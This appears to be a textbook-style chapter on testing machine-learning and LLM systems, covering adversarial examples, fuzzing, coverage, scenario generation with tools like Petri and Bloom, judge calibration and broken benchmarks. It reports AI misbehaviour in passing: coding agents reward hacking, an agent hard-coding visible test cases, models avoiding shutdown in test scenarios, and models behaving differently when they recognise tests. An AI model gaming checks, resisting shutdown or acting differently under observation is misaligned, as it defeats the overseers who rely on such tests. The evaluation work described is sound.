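In early experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixel values of handwritten digits by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People could still read the digits, but the error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. A neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of digits altered in the same way, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Changing each pixel of a photograph by 0.007, too little to see, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, assigned to it.

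Goodfellow and colleagues also trained the digit network on altered examples, which lowered its error rate on such attacks from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86 to 90 percent, as the linear argument would predict. Not everyone accepts that argument as an explanation of real networks, though the method works whether or not it is correct. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

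Newer systems that combine a language model with an image encoder also have these weaknesses. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on the images reduced the performance of models with ordinary encoders to nearly zero. Randomly transforming each image before the model processed it restored performance to about the level of models trained to resist attack. The damaging patterns seem fragile, so they are unlikely to arise by accident when someone takes, crops and compresses a photograph.

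### Mutation and fuzzing

Gradient methods require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as online services rarely give. These methods also work poorly on text, because a tester can't change a word by a small numerical amount. Testers can instead alter the input, run the model and look at the result.

The simplest version, which programmers call fuzzing, is to run software on large numbers of random or randomly altered inputs. Hall and Burt (2019), in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, recommend starting with random inputs when a developer has no better idea, because they can expose many kinds of software and maths bugs. They also run a more systematic search on a model that predicts credit card default, and find that low payments in the two most recent months produce strikingly high predicted risks.

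A fuzzer for ordinary software can look for crashes, but a model doesn't crash when it gives a wrong answer. The tester therefore needs an oracle, a way to determine the right answer for each altered input. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of short computer programs. They mutated each program's input according to the input's type, then ran the program to get the right answer. They did this ten times for each of 684 programs from a public benchmark.

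| Model | Original inputs | Mutated inputs | Programs with all ten mutated inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

The middle column is an average over random mutations. The last column is closer to an adversarial measure, because a single failure in ten tries counts against the program.

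GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points, although it was newer and nominally much stronger than GPT-5 Nano. Its accuracy fell to about 76 percent when the researchers kept the inputs but renamed the variables or rearranged the code. The model may have seen the published questions in training, which may explain the drop, since any change to them lowered its score by a similar amount. The researchers also used each company's default settings, which may have given GPT-5.2 less time to reason than the other two models. The result is a good reason to distrust a score of 99 percent on a public benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about what the model could do at its best.

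The mutations also produced inputs that crash the program, a kind of input the original benchmark left out. GPT-5.2 predicted the correct error for 14.8 percent of these, compared with 48.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 72.0 percent for GPT-5 Nano. The prompt asked for an output value, which may have led the models to invent one.

### Search guided by a score

Random mutation treats every passing test alike. A guided search also uses how close each test came to failing. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, apply this idea to assistants built on language models, including one that recommends places to drivers. The search works as follows:

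1. The tester lists features of a request and their possible values. They cover content (type of place, cuisine, minimum rating), style (politeness, slang) and disturbances such as missing words or "hm".
2. The program picks 20 random combinations, and a language model turns each into a request. A polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4 becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
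3. The assistant answers, and the program scores each answer from 0 to 1. One score compares the recommended places with the request, and a model judge supplies another for the wording.
4. The program favours the requests with the lowest scores and makes new ones from them. Crossover swaps features between two requests. For example, "restaurant, Italian, 4" and "bar, German, 5" can become "bar, Italian, 5" and "restaurant, German, 4". Mutation changes individual features at random.
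5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new combinations until time runs out, then reports every request that scored below a threshold.

The navigation task has 11,664,000 combinations of features. In a larger follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) gave each method two hours, enough for roughly 900 tests. They also tried a version that rewards requests that differ from the failures it has already found. The table shows the average number of failures per run for assistants using GPT-5.

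| Assistant | Random | Guided by score | Guided by score and variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, open-source | 56 | 209 | 116 |
| Navigation, BMW | 123 | 191 | 142 |
| Car functions, open-source | 40 | 133 | 76 |

Guiding the search helped much less on some systems. On BMW's prototype for controlling car functions, also with GPT-5, random testing found 32 failures, while the search guided by score and variety found 29.

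The score-guided search also tended to find failures that were similar to one another. Sorokin and colleagues pooled all the failures, sorted them into clusters and drew equally large samples from each method. Averaged over all the systems, the score-guided search's samples covered 72 percent of the clusters, compared with 78 percent for both random testing and the search that rewarded variety. Because the samples were the same size, these percentages show how varied each method's failures are, not how many kinds it found in total. A search that finds four times as many failures may still find more kinds overall.

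Some of the failures are also minor or doubtful. In the navigation tests, the judge's score weights relevance at 0.55, brevity at 0.3 and a useful follow-up at 0.15. A relevant answer with a good follow-up but far too many words would score 0.70, below the pass mark of 0.75, so it would count as a failure, as would recommending a restaurant that doesn't exist. The judge was unreliable on this task, with an F1 score of 0.71 against human ratings. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are real failures with the share of real failures that the judge flags, and 1 is perfect. A search for low scores will therefore also find good answers that the judge scores too low.

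### Neuron coverage

Fuzzers for ordinary software often use code coverage. They keep an altered input if it makes the program execute lines that no earlier test reached, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. *TensorFuzz* (2018) brought this kind of fuzzing to neural networks, which first required defining coverage for a network.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, had proposed an answer the year before. They noted that a single random input could execute all of a network's code while strongly activating less than 10 percent of its neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. They therefore counted neurons instead of lines. For a test set *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*, neuron coverage is

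$$\frac{\big|\{n\in N:\ \max_{x\in T}\mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\}\big|}{|N|}$$

A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds the threshold on at least one test. In a network with six neurons, the same tests might cover four neurons (67 percent) with a threshold of 0 but only one (17 percent) with a threshold of 0.75.

DeepXplore uses gradients to change unlabelled inputs, looking for changes that both activate new neurons and make several models for the same task disagree. If one model steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. In one case, a steering model correctly turned left on a road scene but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. The tool found thousands of such errors, on average about one per second for each model. It can't find errors that all the models share, and different networks often misclassify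 the same adversarial example, as Goodfellow and colleagues had noted.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that tools like DeepXplore find faults because they search for adversarial inputs, and that high neuron coverage probably contributes little.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a term to two standard attacks that rewarded more even activation of the neurons. They varied its strength to produce 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage, then measured the correlation between coverage and attack success for each combination of eight models, four thresholds and two attacks. The correlation was strongly positive in only 2 of the 64 combinations, both with the same model and attack, and negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and to push the model's predictions towards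 a few classes.

This is strong evidence against using coverage as a goal for generating tests, but weaker evidence against using it to measure existing tests. The extra term competed with the attack, and the average success rate fell from 65 to 35 percent as the term's weight rose from zero to its maximum. Some of the negative correlation may therefore come from the way the researchers raised coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that neuron coverage isn't useless, but warn against treating it as the objective.

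### Attempts to rescue coverage

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) agreed that the original measure misses faults and proposed NLC instead, which measures how much the outputs of neurons in a layer vary and how they vary together. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two.

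NLC's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.4 percent below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

Another reply is that the critics tested the wrong kind of failure. According to Kim and colleagues, work on coverage has focused on adversarial examples and mostly neglected ordinary errors. *NPC* (2022) found that the original neuron coverage measure rose as the test set contained more ordinary errors, but not always as it contained more adversarial examples. Neuron coverage may therefore be a better indicator of ordinary errors than the main criticism suggests, though the evidence is thin.

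In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of errors on a language model's coverage from the effect of adding new inputs. They made two altered versions of each text that a model had classified correctly. One had a harmless change, such as "Htow" for "How", and the other had a similar change that made the model fail, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage detects faults, the second version should raise coverage much more than the first.

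On average, failing inputs raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than harmless ones. One measure counts neurons whose outputs go outside the range seen in training. For models with the same general design as Llama 2, harmless changes raised this measure by 21.6 points and failing ones by 22.1. Many of these differences were statistically significant but too small to be useful. As expected, coverage usually rose with the variety of the test set. It did so in 26 of 33 comparisons under one definition of variety and 30 of 33 under another. Ren and colleagues used older models, such as BERT and Llama 2, and measuring coverage on much larger ones would take more computation.

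The comparison with code coverage fails mainly because a network's mistakes usually depend on how strongly many neurons respond together, and each of those neurons may already have been active in earlier tests. In ordinary code, a bug in a line can't show up until a test runs that line. A developer could use neuron coverage as a rough check that a test set isn't too repetitive, but a high figure isn't good evidence that few faults remain.

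### Whether a failure exists and how often it occurs

If the oracle is right, a failing input proves that the model has a fault, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter it. In the linear example, the worst change reversed the decision, but random noise of the same size would almost never do so. A model can work well in ordinary use even if a small change to almost any input could make it fail.

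The number of failures a search finds isn't a failure rate either. The score-guided search found 209 failures in the open-source navigation assistant because it kept returning to requests like those that had already failed. Even the 56 failures from random testing don't show how often the assistant fails for drivers. As with CheckList's templates, the test requests didn't have the same mix of slang, missing words and types of place as real requests.

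A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because it may have missed the inputs on which the model fails. The 3/*n* rule applies only to random tests, so 1,000 guided tests without a failure don't set an upper limit on the failure rate.

Some failures are too rare to find with a random sample of practical size. If a model fails once in a million requests, 1,000 tests have a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, but a service with 10 million requests a day will have about ten failures daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks by extrapolation. For each query in a test sample, they measure the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny without being zero. The largest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast the largest probability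 in a much larger sample. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

How often a failure occurs in ordinary use matters less when someone is trying to cause it. An attacker can keep altering a malicious program until a malware detector misses it, so one weakness may be enough, even if it is rare in ordinary files. For the same reason, people probe language models for unwanted behaviour before and after release, both by hand and with other models.

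### Artificial changes and natural hard cases

Artificial changes are easy to make and interpret, because the tester knows exactly what changed and the correct answer usually stays the same. Natural hard cases are scarcer, need labels and often combine several difficulties. But artificial changes can leave out what makes the natural case hard. A digitally darkened daytime photograph lacks the light of headlights and street lamps, so a steering model that handles it may still fail at dusk.

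Some artificial changes are close to what users do. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering text, notes that real inputs contain typos, inconsistent capital letters and reworded phrases. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that stronger models handled surface changes that kept a maths problem's meaning, though every model got worse under some kind of change. Gradient attacks, by contrast, create pixel patterns that a camera is unlikely to produce.

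A developer who finds a failure on an artificial input can check whether similar real inputs also cause it. If a darkened image makes a steering model turn the wrong way, the developer can collect real photographs taken at dusk, in tunnels and in heavy shade, and measure the model's error rate on them. If the model handles them well, the failure on the darkened image is still a fault, but fixing it can probably wait unless an attacker could exploit it.

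## Building test scenarios, data and pass criteria

To test a steering model on photographs taken at dusk, a developer needs the photographs and the correct steering direction for each. An assistant that deals with customers needs more elaborate tests. A test scenario has an input, a surrounding state (documents, tools, earlier conversation) and a pass criterion, the stated condition for accepting an output or course of action.

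### A scenario for a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A tester could write this scenario by hand:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | "The coffee grinder I bought from you has stopped working. I'd like my money back." |
| Order record | One grinder, £80, delivered 36 days ago |
| Stock record | Four grinders of the same model |
| Policy | Customers can return unwanted goods for a refund within 30 days of delivery. The shop replaces faulty goods for a year, or refunds them if it has no replacement. |
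| Permitted actions | Look up orders and stock, order a replacement, refund up to £100, pass the case to staff |
| Pass criterion | The database contains one replacement order and no refund, and the reply tells the customer that a new grinder is coming |

The right outcome depends on the stock record as well as the message. If the record showed no grinders, the agent should refund £80. Changing the stock count gives the tester a second scenario, and an agent that never checks the stock will fail one of the two.

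Each condition in the pass criterion catches a different failure. If the criterion required only that there be no refund, an agent that did nothing would pass. Published benchmarks have had this fault. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks, which found that do-nothing agents passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks in one of them. Without the condition on the reply, the agent could promise a refund, send a grinder and still pass. A criterion can also be too strict. A program that searched the reply for the word "replacement" would wrongly fail "We're sending you a new grinder."

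Anyone could write the customer's message, and an engineer could fill in the records, but someone who knows how the shop applies its policy has to set the pass criterion. The written policy doesn't settle whether a loyal customer can have a refund after 36 days as a gesture of goodwill, or whether the shop wants a photograph of the fault first. It also doesn't settle when the agent should pass a case to staff, which might be a sensible precaution or, if the agent does it every time, a sign that the agent is useless. If the tester guesses the answers, the test will measure whether the agent matches those guesses, which may differ from what the shop wants.

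### Where the data comes from

Testers can take cases from real logs, ask experts to write them, or generate them with a program or a language model.

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real logs | High, for existing users | Many common cases, few rare ones, none before release | Contain personal data | Cheap to collect, expensive to label |
| Expert-written cases | Often tidier than real messages | Good for known risks and rarely used rules | Little risk if the details are invented | High for each case |
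| Generated cases | Varies, often recognisably artificial | Wide, but shaped by the generator's habits | Little risk unless the generator sees real records | Cheap to produce, but people have to check them |

A log entry is also only part of a scenario. To reuse last month's complaint about a grinder, the tester has to reconstruct the stock record as it stood that day and decide what the agent should have done.

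The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in Singapore in which specialist testers examined applications that other organisations had built or adopted. Most participants had trouble finding or generating realistic data that covered edge cases and possible attacks. Privacy and security rules limited the testers' access to data, the applications' standing instructions and even the applications themselves. Testers also needed human experts to supply correct answers and check automated grades, but those experts were in high demand.

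The teams spent so much time deciding what to test and how that they had little left for running the tests. Most testers used a few hundred cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

Sully and Mohiuddin, in essays for the same report, suggest ways to get more out of scarce data. Sully recommends altering real examples with typing errors, paraphrases and swapped names. Mohiuddin recommends generating thousands of varied cases by simulation, because rare failures are too hard to find by brute force. Catching a failure that occurs in 0.01 percent of cases, with 99.99 percent confidence, takes about 92,000 random prompts. Mohiuddin estimates about 10,000, so the correct figure strengthens the case against brute force.

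### Having a model write the scenarios

AdaTest, a 2022 tool, let a person and a language model share the work that CheckList's templates had left to people. The person wrote a few tests to start, and the model proposed similar ones. The tool ran these on the system under test and listed the likely failures first. The person kept the valid tests, which the model then used as examples for its next proposals.

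Newer tools also generate the surrounding state. Anthropic released one of them, Petri, in October 2025 because there were more behaviours to check than researchers could test by hand. A person writes a seed instruction describing a situation. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the model under test calls, and a judge model scores the transcript. For the refund agent, a seed might ask for a customer who invents a fault to get around the 30-day limit. The auditor would make up the customer, the order and the stock.

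Bloom starts from a description of a behaviour instead of a situation. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

1. A model reads the description and any example transcripts, and writes a detailed account of what the test should measure.
2. A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, each with a user, a setting and standing instructions for the model under test.
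3. A model acts out each scenario, playing the user and the tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Petri suits exploration, so a researcher might discover a behaviour with it and then use Bloom to measure how widespread that behaviour is. Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026, when version 3.0 combined the two tools. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes how Bloom now writes the seed instructions that Petri's users would otherwise supply.

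People still do much of the work on seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the library to 181 seeds, describes how the developers brainstormed situations, tried drafts on several models, read the transcripts and revised. When a seed was vague, the auditor filled the gaps with implausible details. The developers often fixed this by adding background, such as specific names and places. A business testing its own assistant has to supply the same kind of detail about its customers and rules.

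### Whether generated scenarios test the right behaviour

Nobody knows how often a model shows a behaviour such as flattery, so researchers can't check a generated test's results against a known rate. Gupta and colleagues instead gave models secret instructions to display one of ten odd traits, and compared their Bloom scores with those of the same models without the instructions. The scores clearly separated the two for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often in the transcripts. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong trait, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtle tendencies that nobody planted.

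A set of scenarios can be less varied than its size suggests. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each, so it gives less information than 50 distinct scenarios would.

The choice of model to write the test questions also matters. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model. The model that acts out the scenarios also affects the result. For one planted trait, a tendency to become more and more peppy, models with and without the trait differed by about 6 points on the ten-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 acted out the conversations and by 1 point when GPT-5 did.

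Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that the information given to the auditor can matter just as much. They used Petri to test whether a coding agent would reward hack, here by using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. They tested four pairs of auditor and target models, with 20 runs for almost every combination of pair and condition. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without it.

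Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Slater and colleagues got most of the same increase by supplying only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark, so the auditor had probably learned what kind of trap to set rather than the target's particular weaknesses. A score from such a tool therefore depends on both the model and the test setup, and developers should compare models only on the same setup.

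People can catch some bad scenarios by reading them. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators reviewed 160 of 960 generated scenarios and agreed on whether 147 of them (91.9 percent) passed or failed. This is raw agreement, which can be high by chance when nearly all scenarios pass. The most common faults were unclear roles or tasks and scenarios that didn't match the risk they were meant to test. Mismatches are especially harmful because the results are then counted as evidence about a behaviour the scenario didn't test.

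### Whether they look real

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Petri's auditor could invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake tool results when it didn't have enough guidance. The institute built its own setup that imitated the coding assistant Claude Code in detail.

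*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript and asking which was the test. If the tests were perfectly realistic, the judge would be wrong half the time. It was wrong 4.6 percent of the time on Petri's ordinary reward-hacking tests. When the auditor could copy from real standing instructions, tool definitions and codebases, the judge's error rate rose to 32.8 percent. The target model's rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, though it did in two of the pairs that Slater and colleagues tested with other models.

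Better materials can't make an implausible situation plausible. In a scenario where a model learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, using real materials alone left the rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0 percent, and rewriting it and using real materials raised it to 19.3 percent.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar result for conversations. The auditor could get messages from a second language model, whose prompt contained many real users' messages to imitate. This raised the rate at which the opening message fooled the judge from 23 to 47 percent, but whole conversations became no more convincing. The judge still noticed that they dealt with harmful subjects and followed a neat storyline, whereas people in a real crisis rarely explain their troubles in such an orderly way.

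People can be easier to convince than models that a scenario is realistic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combined handwritten scenarios with ones generated using Petri and Bloom, and people screened every generated scenario. A hundred participants then rated the scenarios' realism at 4.10 out of 5 on average, but that rating doesn't show whether a model would recognise the scenarios as tests.

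Making a test more realistic can also weaken it. Petri 2.0 revised its seeds and added a filter that made the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3 percent in the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested. But some models then took less initiative. The developers read the transcripts and concluded that the opportunities for bad behaviour had become so subtle that models sometimes missed them. A lower rate of bad behaviour could therefore mean only that the models missed more of these opportunities.

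These problems are probably smaller for a refund agent. The shop can use the agent's real instructions and tools, and a broken grinder is an ordinary event. The customer is harder to imitate. Caban describes an experiment on simulated shopping tasks in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. They also made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones than it did in tests with real people.

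### Growing a test set from failures

Developers rarely know all the test cases they need before they start. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026; first released October 2025) reports interviews with five practitioners who kept discovering requests they hadn't expected. They usually responded by adding a line to the prompt and quickly checking a few outputs. Their test cases were often just a list in a shared document.

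Lee and Kahng built a system in which the prompt and the test set grow together. One of their examples is a bank's chatbot that should answer only questions about finance:

1. A language model reads the current prompt and writes requests that it may not cover clearly, such as how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs.
2. The chatbot refuses because the question mentions employment. The developer marks this as wrong and gives a reason: the bot should answer questions about credit scores whatever the context.
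3. The system writes three similar requests, and the developer labels the answers. If the bot handles some of them well, the developer can make the reason more specific.
4. The system suggests a new line for the prompt, which the developer can edit or reject.
5. The failure and the similar cases join the test set. The system runs the new prompt on the whole set, and a model judge, guided by the developer's earlier labels, gives provisional grades.

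The three similar requests help stop the developer from writing a rule that fixes only one sentence. Running the whole set shows whether the new rule breaks something that used to work.

Sixteen students tried the system and a simpler version without generated cases or suggested revisions. They had up to ten minutes with each to write instructions for moderating online comments.

| | Simpler version | Full system |
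|---|---|---|
| Cases in the test set, average | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Cases that exposed a failure | 26.7% | 51.9% |
| Agreement with the student's own labels (F1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The last row matters most because it comes from 20 real comments that weren't in the students' test sets. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.024). The study doesn't show which feature caused it, since the full system also suggested wording for the prompt. The students labelled the 20 comments after using each version, so the examples they had just seen could also have influenced which answers they considered correct.

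In a separate simulation with fixed moderation rules, Lee and Kahng compared ways of asking a model for test cases. When they asked for typical comments, 3 percent exposed a failure, compared with 64 percent when they asked for comments near the limits of the current prompt. As with other searches for failures, the pass rate on such a test set doesn't estimate the pass rate in use.

### Deciding whether an output passes

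For the refund agent, a program can check that the database contains a replacement order and no refund. Rules like this take little compute, give the same result every time and work well when the criterion concerns a number, a file or a final state, but they work badly on free text. Caban cites a study in which a program that searched answers for expected strings agreed with human graders hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.05. Agreement with the human graders was 0.57 for a single model judge and 0.43 for a panel of three models, while two people agreed with each other at 0.84.

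Human judgment is therefore the usual standard for tone, relevance and whether an explanation would mislead a customer, but it is slow and expensive. One practitioner whom Lee and Kahng interviewed could arrange a human review only about once a month. Model judges can grade every version of a product, but someone has to check how often they are wrong.

Gupta and colleagues compared 11 model judges with people on 40 Bloom transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with human scores, at 0.86. They had refined the judging instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which may have helped Opus 4.1. A high rank correlation shows only that the judge puts transcripts in nearly the same order as people do. A judge that gave every transcript two points too many would have a perfect correlation, but it could still count far too many transcripts as showing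 the behaviour.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A developer can correct a pass rate if people have measured two things about the judge: *q*₁, the share of good outputs it passes, and *q*₀, the share of bad outputs it fails. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge's pass rate will be

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the good outputs that the judge passes, and the second is the bad ones that it passes by mistake. Solving for θ gives

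$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is when the medical test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation.

Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of good outputs and fails 70 percent of bad ones, and the observed pass rate is 80 percent. The true share of good outputs is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77 percent. Out of 1,000 outputs, 769 are good and the judge passes 731 of them. It also passes 69 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 800.

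The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. If only half the outputs were good, the same judge would pass 62.5 percent. The judge also makes differences between versions look smaller, because a true improvement of 10 points raises the observed pass rate by only 6.5 points.

The corrected figure is less certain than the observed one because the judge's error rates are estimates too. Suppose people measured those error rates on 100 good and 100 bad outputs, and the judge then graded 1,000 others. The 95 percent interval for the true rate would run from about 70 to 84 percent. Without the correction, the developer would report 80 percent, plus or minus 2.5 points, which is far too narrow a range.

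*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines when the correction gives misleading results. Dividing by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 magnifies any error in the numerator. For the judge in the example, the divisor is 0.65, so an error of 1 percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes about 1.5 points. For a judge that passes 80 percent of good outputs and fails only 40 percent of bad ones, the divisor is 0.2, and the same error becomes 5 points.

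Reusing one model's calibration for another is also risky. Suppose a new version of the refund agent is still right 77 percent of the time, but its wrong answers are more fluent, and the judge now fails only 60 percent of them. The judge will pass about 82 percent of the new outputs. With the old calibration, the formula converts that to an estimated accuracy of 80 percent, and the developer sees an improvement of more than 3 points that didn't happen. To avoid this, people need to label some outputs from each version.

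### Criteria that change as people read

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people often don't know what a good output is before they start grading, although everything above assumes they do. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria and automatic checks, asks a person to grade some outputs, and selects the checks that best match the grades. People needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen.

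A manager at the shop might start with the pass criterion "follows the refund policy". After reading a reply that correctly offers a new grinder but hints that the customer broke the old one, the manager might add that the agent mustn't blame customers. Replies that passed before may now fail, and a judge calibrated on the old grades is out of date.

Criteria drift supports Husain's advice to read outputs before writing the criteria. But a team that keeps revising its criteria can unintentionally settle on ones that favour its new version. A reasonable compromise is to revise the criteria using one set of outputs, then freeze them and grade both the old and new versions on a fresh set. If the fresh outputs reveal another gap in the criteria, the team should regrade both versions under the revised criteria.

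Agreement between graders shows whether others can apply the final criteria, but researchers often don't report it. In August 2026, Caban surveyed 55 papers related to evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose papers to cover different kinds of problem, so the share in the whole field may differ. Five of the 55 contained no ratings of their own. Others graded by fixed rules, so they had no second grader to compare, though researchers could still have checked the rules against human judgement.

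Caban also concludes that about 80 percent of the papers used an unsuitable measure, reported a measure incompletely or had none, but this figure is less reliable. Three language models independently coded the same papers. They and Caban agreed well on which measure each paper reported (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83) but much less on whether it suited the study (0.54). The models also had to quote evidence for their answers, and Caban couldn't find 8 to 10 percent of the quotations in the papers.

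### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified shows that a test set can contain many faults even after careful checking. It consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. For each one, a model gets the description and the code and writes a change, which must pass tests that the model can't see. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

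In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions with a different name failed.
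- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description didn't request. One came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one of them.
- The other 5.1 percent had various faults.

The 59.4 percent is a share of the problems OpenAI selected because a model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

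Some models did pass nearly impossible problems, which pointed to another fault. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. A published test becomes less useful as models learn its answers in training, because a rising score then partly measures memorization.

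OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated checks marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these more closely and confirmed that 200 were broken, while engineers found 249 broken tasks in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

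The engineers judged that weak tests, which could accept an incomplete fix, were the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks. The best models scored 80.3 percent on the benchmark. If only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks.

Both benchmarks took their tests from code changes that programmers had made for each other. The original programmer wrote those tests to check one solution, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. Scenarios based on old support cases can have the same problem. If a member of staff once refunded a grinder because the customer had already received two faulty ones, "refund £80" is a fair criterion only if the scenario mentions the earlier grinders.

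### Visible and unseen cases

A sound test can also lose its value when developers, or the coding agents they use, can see it while they work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build new agents from written requirements, for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. For each job, the builder could test its work on two visible cases, and the researchers then graded the finished agent on six unseen ones.

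In eleven runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but those agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One builder had written the two visible cases into its program.

Fitting the program to the examples explains only part of this gap. By design, the unseen cases covered parts of the requirements that the visible ones left out, so a builder could also fail by ignoring the written instructions. In five other tasks, builders had to improve an existing agent, and the comparison is cleaner because both sets of cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones.

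On two jobs, showing the builders two cases instead of none raised the average score on unseen cases by about 30 points. Showing them four instead of two made no difference on one job and lowered the score on the other, though with only three runs for each condition, some of this could be chance.

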